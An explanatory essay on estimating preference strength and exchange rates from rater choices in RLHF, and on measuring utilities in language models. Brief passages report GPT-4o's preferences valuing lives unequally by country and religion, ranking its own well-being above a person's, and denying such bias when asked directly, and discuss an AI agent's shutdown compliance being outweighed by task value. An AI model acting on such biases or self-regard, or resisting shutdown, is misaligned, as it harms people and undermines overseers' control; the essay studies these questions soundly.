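Meta's raters for Llama 2 compared pairs of responses and rated how strongly they preferred the one they chose. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that raters agreed with one another more often when the responses were clearly different. The helpfulness reward model matched their choice in 80.7% of pairs where they rated one response "significantly better" and in 54.7% of pairs where they rated the difference negligible or were unsure.

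The link no longer holds when raters choose both improvements nearly every time. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of two pairs of answers. The first pair differs only by an obvious spelling mistake, while in the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Suppose raters choose the correct spelling 98% of the time and the accurate information 99.9% of the time. The Bradley-Terry gaps are 3.9 and 6.9, so by this measure the accurate information is worth less than twice as much as the correct spelling. The developer would need hundreds of choices between the same two answers to measure even this difference, and most datasets have only one choice per pair.

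An error that is easy to miss causes the opposite problem. If raters overlooked a wrong dose so often that they chose the correct answer only 60% of the time, the gap would be 0.4, about a tenth of the gap for the spelling mistake.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm can use ordinal data to pick the model a developer most prefers from those available in every case. Ordinal data here record only which of two responses to a prompt the developer prefers. The proof assumes that the developer's preferences over language models are complete and transitive, and that they satisfy continuity and independence, two conditions from the theory of gambles. Continuity rules out infinitely large differences in value. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. Together, these assumptions imply that the developer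 ranks models by their average reward on each prompt, added up over all prompts.

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. One model gets only the dose right, and the other gets only the date right. Two developers both prefer the right answer to each prompt, so they supply identical data, but one cares more about the dose and the other about the date. An algorithm that receives identical data returns the same model to both, so one developer gets the model it likes less, even if both supply more data of the same kind.

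The theorem only concerns what an algorithm can guarantee in every case. If one available model is best on every prompt, ordinal data are enough to find it. The theorem also assumes that each comparison stays within one prompt. Asking each developer which of the two models they prefer would settle the example, even though their answers would also be ordinal.

Choices between gambles could also supply the missing information, as they did for von Neumann and Morgenstern, but it might take many of them. In Helzner's simulations, including gambles with known odds made the utilities identifiable in principle, but narrowed the intervals around them by less than 1% for the same number of choices.

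Finally, the theorem assumes the records contain no noise. If raters' choices had exactly the noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, enough repeated choices would reveal the size of each gap. Whitfill and Slocum's case against the model therefore rests not on the theorem but on examples like the spelling mistake and on the lack of repeated choices.

### Asking raters what they would pay

Length may not work as a common unit across prompts, because a rater may mind long answers more on some subjects than on others. A rater who would accept 200 extra words to correct the canal's date and 2,000 to correct the dose values the second correction ten times as much only if a hundred extra words bother them equally on both prompts. Whitfill and Slocum use money as the unit instead. They ask for the most that a rater would pay to get the better response rather than the worse one. This willingness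 to pay is an indifference point because at any higher price, the rater would keep the money and take the worse response.

They then train the reward model to make the difference between the two rewards equal to the stated amount w, by minimising

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)².

If utility is linear in money, the amount equals the difference in utility. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, given accurate amounts for every pair of responses to every prompt, maximising the average of these rewards selects the most preferred available model. In their experiments, they use a version of DPO with the same squared error.

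The CardinalPrefs dataset contains over 25,000 judgments on responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, reported that stating an amount made each item take 6–10% longer. Each training item has an amount from one labeler. Several labelers judged a separate set and agreed about 67% of the time.

Whitfill and Slocum count the distribution of the amounts as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model because it has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. This argument is weak because the model assumes that the noise in repeated choices between two responses is logistic, but does not constrain how the gaps vary between pairs.

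They also compared how well two models predicted stated amounts on held-out pairs. The model trained on amounts had a 55.92% lower mean squared error than the one trained only on choices. This shows that the amounts contain more than random noise, but not that they measure preference strength accurately, because the test compares predictions with more stated amounts. If the labelers consistently exaggerated the value of polite answers, a model that learned the exaggeration would do better on this test.

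A more independent test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labelers could judge which model they preferred overall. Training on stated amounts selected a preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, their success rates were 92% and 33%, which add up to more than 100% because a tie counted as a success for both. However, Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, so the advantage may be an overestimate.

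One simulation used a reward model as the true preference. It gave one method the model's exact reward differences and the other only the winner of each comparison. The method with exact differences achieved a 50% higher average reward. Real labelers can't supply such precise numbers, so 50% is closer to an upper limit on the benefit.

The last experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the labelers' actual judgments. The first five rows of the table give the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model ranked the preferred response higher.

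| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since training on amounts lowered accuracy on style and raised it on substance. But many of the figures are close to chance, and they depend heavily on the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the shares for all pairs were 50% and 65%. With a stronger penalty, both were 34%, well below chance. On tests of knowledge and truthfulness, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

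The labelers never paid the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues for the claim that real and hypothetical payments don't usually differ greatly. If a labeler doubles every amount, the result doesn't change, because Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This assumes that preferences vary equally in strength for all five people. Exaggeration matters if it is greater for some improvements than for others. For example, people might overstate what they would pay to correct a medical error because a low figure looks callous.

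Assuming that utility is linear in money is reasonable for small sums but less so for large ones. Suppose a rater has $20 to spend, and their utility is the logarithm of the money they have left. Paying $10 reduces their utility 13.5 times as much as paying $1, so a tenfold difference in payments understates the difference in value. The data also don't match the theorem, which is about the developer's preferences, because the amounts come from hired labelers, who have no personal stake in whether the dose is right.

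### Graded ratings and margins

Many datasets record preference strength in a coarser form. Llama 2's raters chose among four labels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to use such labels, each of which requires the developer to choose some numbers.

For Llama 2, Meta added a margin, m, which changes the loss to −log σ(gap − m), where the gap is the difference in reward. Meta tried values of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four labels. When m is 3, a gap of 3 has the same loss as a gap of 0 without the margin, so training keeps widening the gap. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) adds a similar term to DPO.

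Another method multiplies the loss so that a mistake on a strong preference adds more to it. The developers of the HelpSteer2 dataset used multipliers of 1, 2 and 3, while *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a version with 1, 3 and 10. The remaining method treats each label as a probability, for example 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest. These probabilities set the target reward gaps at 2.9 and 0.6.

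Weighting choices by how strongly the rater prefers an answer can move the estimated indifference point. Suppose the rater with k = 2 and s = 1 says "significantly better" whenever they pick the corrected answer and "slightly better" whenever they pick the shorter one. If those labels get multipliers of 3 and 1, the fitted log-odds of picking the corrected answer rise by ln 3, or about 1.1, at every length. The estimated indifference point becomes 310 words per error, although the rater's choices split evenly at 200.

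Afsharrad and colleagues estimate the numbers from the data instead. Their model, an ordered logit, adds logistic noise to the gap and assigns a label based on which interval the result falls in. With boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, a result of 1 would be "slightly better", 2 would be "better" and 4 would be "significantly better". They fit the boundaries along with the rewards during training.

For the top label, the ordered logit gives exactly the margin loss, with the boundary at 3 as the margin. Weaker labels such as "slightly better" have an upper boundary as well as a lower one, so the ordered logit, unlike the margin loss, narrows a gap that has grown too wide for the label.

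Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models on two datasets and scored them on two benchmarks. The version of their method with the same boundaries in both directions had the highest average in 7 of the 12 combinations. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Fitting boundaries to an already trained reward model reached at most 16.1% and 48.7% on the same two measures.

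The scale of the rewards remains arbitrary. If a model fits every label correctly, multiplying all its rewards and boundaries by the same number greater than one lowers the loss further, so Afsharrad and colleagues had to add a penalty on large boundaries. This arbitrary scale doesn't affect exchange rates, because multiplying all the rewards by a common factor leaves them unchanged. The top label's lack of an upper boundary is a more serious limit. If a spelling correction and a dose correction both earn "significantly better", the labels again don't distinguish them, however much more the rater cares about the dose.

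### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, and recording the time adds no work. Sawarni and colleagues use a model from psychology in which a rater accumulates evidence until it reaches a limit. The running total starts at zero and drifts by the reward gap r in each unit of time, with random noise on top. The rater picks one response if the total reaches +a and the other if it reaches −a, so a measures caution. The model implies that

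P(better response) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar)) and average time = a · tanh(ar) / r.

The table shows the results when a = 1. At a gap of zero the average time is a², or 1.

| Reward gap | Picks the better response | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Doubling the gap from 2 to 4 hardly changes the choices but halves the decision time. Response times are therefore most informative at large gaps, where choices are least informative. For rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their estimate from choices and times grows only polynomially.

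If the rater's caution, a, is unknown, the method recovers only the reward gap divided by a. A rater who takes more care over medical questions would then seem to have weaker preferences about them. The recorded time also includes reading time, which the model treats as a separate delay. This especially affects trade-offs between errors and length, because offers with more extra words take longer to read whatever the rater thinks of them.

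*ResponseRank* tested response times on MultiPref, a dataset in which a pool of 227 crowdworkers supplied four judgments on each pair of responses. It ranked comparisons by speed only within one rater's work and among texts of similar length, but response times were still useless as a measure of preference strength. This may be because the recorded times included the time raters spent on justifications and other ratings. Using the raters' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points over the ordinary Bradley-Terry method, a difference that was not statistically significant.

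Agreement among the four raters worked much better, with a gain of 3.0 points. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses agreement as a margin and simulates the raters with a language model to save money. The margin is 0 when the simulated raters split evenly, 0.6 when eight out of ten agree, and 1 when all of them do. But agreement measures the strength of the group's preference, not any one rater's. Ten people who each slightly prefer the version without a typo would produce the largest possible margin.

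## When a rater has no single indifference point

All of these methods assume that the rater has an indifference point. Logistic regression fits the line a − bw to any set of choices, so unless b is exactly zero, a/b gives a number of words per error whether or not the rater has such a point.

That number describes the rater only if four conditions hold. Some length must be enough to offset an error (continuity). The rater must be able to rank any two answers or judge them equally good (completeness). The rankings must also be consistent with one another (transitivity) and stay the same when the setting changes. Real raters may break any of these conditions, and each violation makes the fitted number wrong in a different way.

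### When no length offsets an error

A fact-checker who always prefers the answer with fewer errors, and considers length only to break ties, gives accuracy lexical priority. The term comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and use the second only when the first is the same. No k exists for this rater, who prefers the corrected answer however long it is.

Suppose the fact-checker slips on 2% of choices at every length. The log-odds of picking the corrected answer are then always 3.9, so the true slope is zero. The estimated slope differs from zero by chance, and the developer divides by it. With 600 choices, spread over offers of 100, 200 and 300 extra words, a slope error of one standard error gives an estimate of about 1,300 words per error. With 60,000 choices, it gives about 11,000. A slope error in the other direction is just as likely and makes the estimate negative.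 An erratic rater's estimate stabilizes with more data, but the fact-checker's typically grows tenfold in magnitude with every hundredfold increase. Fieller's interval avoids this problem because it is unbounded in 95% of such samples, whatever their size.

Offering 1,000 or 5,000 extra words would separate the fact-checker from the rater with k = 9, who also picks the corrected answer almost every time at 300 words. It can't prove that the fact-checker's priority is absolute, because the fact-checker might refuse a longer offer. This hardly matters to a developer whose model never writes such long answers, because a large finite weight on errors would lead to the same choices.

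Under risk, however, a large weight and an absolute priority differ. If accuracy had absolute priority, the fact-checker would have to read any number of extra pages for a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an error. Few people would do that, which is a reason to doubt that anyone gives accuracy literal lexical priority. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, defend lexical priority for an instruction to an AI agent to shut down. If complying has only finite value, a sufficiently valuable task outweighs it. They therefore give up continuity and rank the agent's options first by compliance and then by success at the task. But under risk, an agent that maximises in this order would sacrifice any amount of useful work for the slightest increase in its chance of complying.

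### When a rater will not rank two answers

Completeness fails if a rater neither prefers one of two answers nor finds them equally good. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses Sartre's example of a student who must either join the Free French forces or stay with his elderly mother, and who finds neither option better. Perhaps he is simply indifferent. The small-improvement test checks this as follows:

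1. The student prefers neither joining nor staying.
2. We improve one option slightly, so that he would contribute a little more to the fight. He prefers this version of joining to the original.
3. If joining and staying were equally good, he would now have to prefer joining, by transitivity.
4. He still has no preference, so the two options were not equally good.

Wang calls such options incommensurable, and machine-learning papers often call them incomparable. The word applies to the options, not to their qualities. One shopper may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, while another can't rank the two bundles.

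Suppose another rater of the Panama answers prefers the corrected answer if it is less than 150 words longer than the short one, prefers the short answer if the difference is more than 300 words, and will not rank them in between. This rater thinks trimming the corrected answer from 200 extra words to 180 improves it, but still will not rank it against the short answer.

Many interfaces force a choice, so suppose the rater answers at random when they have no preference. The developer makes the same number of offers at each 50-word step from 0 to 450 words and fits the usual line. The table compares how often the rater picks the corrected answer with how often the fitted model predicts they will.

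| Extra words | Rater | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 90% |
| 150 | 50% | 79% |
| 200 | 50% | 61% |
| 250 | 50% | 39% |
| 300 | 50% | 21% |
| 350 | 0% | 10% |

The fit gives k = 2.25, the midpoint of the gap, with a choice scale of about 1.8. At 20 choices per length, the 95% interval runs from about 200 to 250 words, and more data would narrow it further. But 225 words has no special meaning for this rater, even though the estimate looks like one from an ordinary, fairly consistent rater. If the rater always chose the short answer when undecided, the estimate would fall to roughly 150 words, and if they always chose the corrected one, it would rise to roughly 300. Even if they choose at random when undecided, the estimate depends on which lengths are offered, and restricting these to 50 to 300 words moves it to about 250.

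A developer can still detect the gap from forced choices by looking at individual lengths. A rater who really had k = 2.25 and s = 1.8 would pick the corrected answer 76% of the time at 160 extra words and 24% of the time at 290. The rater with the gap picks it half the time at both lengths, and about 30 choices at each would usually be enough to tell the two raters apart. Testing with a very small improvement takes many more choices when choices are noisy. For an ordinary rater with k = 2 and s = 1, trimming the corrected answer from 200 extra words to 180 raises its share only from 50% to 55%, which takes several hundred choices to detect.

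Letting raters abstain takes less work, provided the developer keeps the abstentions. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) reports that common practice is to discard pairs that a person can't decide between. In our example, that would leave only choices at 100 words or fewer and at 350 or more. Any k in between fits these choices perfectly, and a standard fitting procedure again gives 225. Recording the abstentions as ties also gives 225.

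Drago and colleagues instead allow four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Their model gives each option a separate utility for each of d qualities. It then takes the differences in utility between the two options and computes a score for each answer:

- first better: half the sum of the differences
- second better: minus half the sum
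- equally good: a constant, α
- incomparable: β + γ√d × the standard deviation of the differences

The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose correcting the error is worth 2 and adding 200 words carries a penalty of 2, with α = 0.5, β = −1 and γ = 1.

| First option compared with second | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
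| Identical | 25% | 25% | 41% | 9% |
| Corrected, 200 words longer | 10% | 10% | 17% | 63% |
| Corrected, 200 words shorter | 77% | 1% | 17% | 4% |

The Bradley-Terry model represents both of the first two rows as a reward gap of zero. Separating them makes training harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more qualities, any model that meets their basic requirements for these four answers has a non-convex loss, so training can stop at a suboptimal solution. The developer must also know the number of qualities in advance.

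Benavoli and colleagues suppose that a rater who is forced to choose weighs the two qualities against each other, rather than answering at random, with a weight that varies around an average from one choice to the next. The choices then look like those of a rater who always uses the average weight but makes mistakes, more often when the qualities conflict strongly. Larger trades can test for this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater with k = 2 and s = 1 accepts 100 extra words to correct one error 73% of the time, and 200 extra words to correct two errors 88% of the time. Under the varying-weight model, the two percentages are equal because doubling the trade also doubles the noise.

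In that case, the fitted k is at least a fair summary of how the rater chooses on average. Benavoli and colleagues still consider current alignment practice flawed from the start because it forces raters to choose. They worry that an AI assistant will mistake a rater's inability to rank options for poor judgment. In their model, an assistant that makes this mistake and is certain of its own estimate never leaves a decision to the human.

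Accepting two answers is also different from being indifferent between them, since a rater can accept both and still prefer one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging three responses to each prompt. At least two responses had majority support on 85 of 107 prompts, or 79%. For example, 1957 and 1963 can both be acceptable dates for Malaysia's independence, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with other territories to form Malaysia in 1963. But the 79% is weak evidence that people see several valid perspectives, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce a figure of about 80%. The ratings also contain no information about k, since nobody compared one response with another.

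### Whether rational people must rank everything

Some defenders of utility functions hold that the rater with the gap has a ranking but doesn't know it. Wang mentions this view, called epistemicism, as a minority position. If it is right, a true k lies between 150 and 300 words, but the fitted interval of 200 to 250 may well not contain it.

Others argue that rational people have complete preferences because anyone without them is open to exploitation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) discusses the most extensive version of this argument, by Johan Gustafsson (2022). Suppose our rater has the corrected answer with 200 extra words. Someone offers to swap it for the short answer, and the rater, who has no preference, agrees. The same person then offers to swap the short answer for a corrected answer with 220 extra words. The rater again has no preference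 and agrees. The rater now has a longer version of the first one and has gained nothing in return.

Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that this does not happen to someone who never accepts an option worse than one they have already turned down. A rater who follows this rule and has given up the 200-word version refuses the 220-word one. The rule makes choices depend on past offers, whereas Gustafsson assumes that only the options still ahead matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think Thornley's reply counts against that assumption, and they note that many decision theorists do not think rationality requires completeness.

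*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) gives a different argument against incomparability. Suppose neither the short Panama answer nor the corrected one is better for a reader, and two lotteries assign these answers to two readers. In the first, a fair coin decides which reader gets the short answer, and the other gets the corrected one. In the second, the coin decides whether both get the short answer or both get the corrected one, and if both get the short answer, the first reader's copy is slightly improved. Each reader has an even chance of each answer in both lotteries, so the second lottery is better for the first reader and just as good for the other. It should therefore be better overall. But if every outcome of the second lottery is incomparable with every outcome of the first, none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first. Anyone who accepts incomparability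 has to explain how the second lottery can still be better or deny that it is.

This is a serious problem for theories of which outcomes are better. It is less informative for a developer, because a real rater could still lack a k even if ideal raters were proved to have complete preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

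### Cycles, framing and the rater's state

A reward model gives each answer one number, so it cannot represent a rater who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. A reasonable shortcut can produce such a cycle. Suppose a rater picks the answer with fewer errors when the lengths differ by at most 100 words, and the shorter answer otherwise. A has 300 words and two errors, B has 400 words and one error, and C has 500 words and none. The rater picks B over A and C over B, but A over C.

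The best-fitting reward function gives all three answers the same score, which implies an exchange rate of 100 words per error. It predicts even odds for three choices that the rater would make the same way every time. To detect this, a developer needs all three comparisons, each repeated. If noise were the cause, the individual choices would vary too. (A majority vote can also cycle when no individual voter does.)

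The Bradley-Terry model's extension to larger sets also assumes that adding a third option leaves the relative odds of the first two unchanged. Developers rely on this when they ask raters to pick the best of several responses and then treat the result as pairwise wins. If a 900-word answer on the same screen made the 500-word Panama answer seem concise, the rater's choices would imply a larger k than if the rater had seen only the original two answers. Showing raters the pair with and without the third answer would reveal the effect.

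Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing and loss aversion among the ways people systematically depart from utility maximisation. A rater might accept 200 extra words to remove an error but want a draft cut by 400 words before letting an error in. A developer who mixed the two kinds of question would get a rate between 200 and 400 words per error, which matches neither of the rater's answers. Asking both questions reveals the difference but not which rate is correct. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that we cannot separate what people want from their biases by looking at choices alone, even if we favour simpler explanations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest treating biases as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly, which would give more weight to choices made after longer thought.

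The rater's state may also matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) extends the Bradley-Terry model so that rewards depend on the rater's state, and the training data then reflect an average over states. Suppose a rater has k = 3 when fresh and k = 1 when tired, and makes half their choices in each state. If they are equally consistent in both, with s = 1, their choices split evenly at 200 extra words. If s falls to 0.5 when they are tired, the even split moves to 233 words, because the more consistent choices have more influence.

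Collecting more choices under the same conditions would not remove such a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose it as a hypothesis and give an audit plan, but they do not measure the effect. They note that most evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from safety labelling and content moderation. Testing for the bias directly would mean repeating the same comparisons early and late in a shift, which requires timestamps and a way to identify each rater.

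*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of this kind, in which ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They were so inconsistent on pairs they had first rated "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models only on pairs rated "much better". That is reasonable for testing, but it would make an indifference point harder to estimate, because choices near even odds are the most informative. The inconsistency doesn't show that these participants lack a stable k, since people with a stable k would also waver near it. An even split at a different length in the second session would be better evidence that k had changed.

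Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a record of choices contains the ranking but not the reasons. They consider reward learning suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off, but think a general assistant should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on.

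Such a standard could help where a rater has no k. A rule that reference answers must give correct dates needs no exchange rate, but a rule that answers should be accurate and concise needs one that someone still has to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that utility functions are useful because they are compact, while a list of past comparisons gives little guidance on new answers. One alternative they mention is a utility that takes a range of values. For the rater with the gap, a range of 150 to 300 words would be more accurate than a single estimate of 225.

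### Misreading what the rater judges

A rater may have a stable exchange rate that the developer misreads because the developer misunderstands what the rater is judging. Research on this problem mostly concerns behaviour that unfolds in steps, such as driving, where raters compare short clips. Developers usually assume that raters judge each clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed instead that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones.

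Their test was a game in which a delivery van loses a point per step on ordinary road, gains a point for each coin, and earns 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose one clip shows the van picking up a coin while driving two cells away from the destination, and another shows it driving two cells towards it. The partial returns are −1 and −2, which favours the first clip. If the best route is the shortest one, the regrets are 3 and 0, which favours the second. If a rater picks the second, a developer who assumes that raters judge by partial return would conclude that coins are bad, because the coin is the only difference in reward between the clips. The inferred exchange rate between coins and steps would then have the wrong sign.

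Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned the rewards beforehand. On held-out choices, the average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means that regret typically assigned a probability of 57% to the choice the person actually made, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual choices well. The most informative pairs had a fixed difference in partial return but varied in the van's prospects at the end of the clip, and those prospects still influenced people's choices. People could also answer "same" or "can't tell", but the researchers excluded the "can't tell" answers.

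The two models agree when both clips start from the same point and run to the end, with no chance involved. The problem therefore doesn't arise when raters compare whole answers to one prompt, as in the Panama example. It could arise if they compared excerpts from long conversations or from an AI agent's unfinished work, since they might favour an excerpt because of the outcome they expect it to lead to.

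In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit a preference model, rather than changing the model. Showing participants each clip's partial return or regret brought their choices closer to the corresponding model, and so did training them to calculate it. Changing the wording of the question had a significant effect only in some settings. Training in partial return still had an effect when participants moved to a new game, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that regret was too tiring to apply while learning a new game.

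Training people to use regret led to learned rewards that more often produced near-optimal driving, but training them to use partial return led to comparatively poor ones, even though their choices fitted that model better. The researchers could tell only because they had taught participants the true rewards. They aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves, but nobody has a true reward function for Panama Canal answers to check that against. Raters trained to accept exactly 200 extra words per error would give very consistent data, but the indifference point would have been chosen by whoever wrote the training.

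## Exchange rates measured in language models

A language model can take the rater's place in these experiments. If a model must choose between the two Panama answers and switches to the short one once the correction takes more than 200 extra words, it has the same indifference point as the rater with k = 2. Here, saying that a model prefers an option means only that it picks that option more often. Most studies involve larger things than the length of an answer, such as money, risk and human lives. Developers now build language models into travel assistants and financial advisers. A user who asks for a good hotel room rarely says how much a harbour view is worth, but the model's choice of room still implies a price for the view.

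An exchange rate measured in a language model need not match anything in the reward model used to train it. Training on the reward model's scores only shifts the probabilities the language model learned from its original training text, so its choices still depend partly on that text. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Utility Engineering* against confusing a reward model with the language model's own values.

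*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies a model of polite speech that psychologists had fitted to people. In the experiment, a friend has baked a cake, and the speaker privately rates it from one to five stars, then must choose one of eight comments, such as "not amazing". The model uses the comments chosen at each rating to estimate how much weight the speaker puts on informing the friend, making the friend feel good, and coming across as honest or kind.

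Murthy and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, in every combination of two preference datasets and two training methods. One of the methods always used ArmoRM as its reward model. After identical training, Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did. Changing the dataset changed the weights but did not close the gap between the models. Each run made only one pass through the preference data, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate, but it is awkward to interpret because the psychologists' model measures information as a log probability and kindness in stars.

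### From forced choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues sought to measure utilities for a much wider range of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually ran each prompt ten times and presented each pair in both orders. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they chose which to compare using a procedure that favoured pairs with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

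They fitted a Thurstone model, an older relative of the Bradley-Terry model. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². In each comparison, the outcome with the higher draw wins, so

P(x beats y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, x wins 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 1, it wins 76% of the time. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this one allows choices about some outcomes to be more erratic than choices about others.

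The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger language models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop coherent value systems as their size increases.

Models also choose by position. On close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into an even split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. As evidence, they show that utilities fitted to the averaged choices predict held-out choices better.

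But an even split could also come from a model that can't rank the two outcomes, or from one whose position bias is stronger than its preference. Suppose a model would pick x over y 73% of the time without position bias (log-odds of 1), and the bias adds 5 to the log-odds of picking option A. The model then picks x 99.8% of the time when x is option A and 1.8% of the time when it is option B. The average is 50.8%, and ten answers in each order would usually look like perfect indifference.

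Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, get around this for models whose internals are public. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. The probability of each token is proportional to exp(u/τ), where u is its logit and τ is a setting called temperature. For the tokens "A" and "B", this gives

P(A) / P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B) / τ),

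which is the Bradley-Terry formula with logits in place of rewards. The researcher can read the gap directly instead of estimating it from repeated answers. In the example above, at a temperature of 1, the gap in favour of "A" is 6 in one order and 4 in the other. Half the difference is 1, which recovers the preference that the averaged answers hid.

Buchanan and Foster used such gaps, or sampled answers where a developer keeps the logits private, to test twelve models on choices between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. All twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. When they moved one portfolio step by step from worse than a fixed alternative to better, the odds of a model choosing it passed through even, so an indifference point existed. Depending on the model, between 86% and 100% of the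 testable triples had no cycles.

The models did much worse on two other tests. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models put an average of more than 95% of the probability on one position. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both others also changed the odds between the original two. Gemma 4 scored lowest on this test, with a score equivalent to about a fifteenfold change in the odds.

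Buchanan and Foster consider the position bias economically harmless because both labels lead to the same portfolio. That is true of identical portfolios, but researchers estimate indifference points from options that are nearly equal in value, where a position bias has the most influence. If a rater with k = 2 and s = 1 had a bias of 1 in the log-odds towards the first answer, their choices would split evenly at 300 extra words when the corrected answer came first and at 100 when it came second.

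### From utilities to numbers of lives

To obtain exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes that were quantities of a good, such as a number of lives in a particular country. For each good they fitted a logarithmic curve,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where b is the utility of one unit and a is the slope. Under this curve every doubling adds the same utility, so going from one life to two adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Setting the curves for two goods X and Y equal gives the number of units of X that match a given number of Y:

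ln N(X) = (a(Y) ln N(Y) + b(Y) − b(X)) / a(X).

In the best-known result, Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's preferences equate roughly ten lives in the United States with one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives with one atheist life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They note that the same model may answer that it favours no country when asked directly.

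When both curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp((b(Y) − b(X)) / a) at every quantity. With an illustrative slope of 0.5, a rate of ten to one requires a utility gap of 1.15, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the number of lives. For example, if the slope is 0.5 for American lives and 0.4 for Japanese lives, and the gap at one life is still 1.15, then one Japanese life matches ten American lives, but 1,000 Japanese lives match only about 2,500 American lives.

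A large rate can also come from a flat curve rather than a strong bias between countries. If the slope were 2, the same gap of 1.15 would make one Japanese life equal to 1.8 American lives. When a model's choices barely respond to the number of lives, the slope a is small, and dividing even a modest gap by it gives a large rate.

Likewise, an error of δ in the utility gap multiplies or divides the estimated quantity by exp(δ / a). The table gives this factor for three values of the slope a.

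| Error in utility | Slope 0.25 | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 55 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

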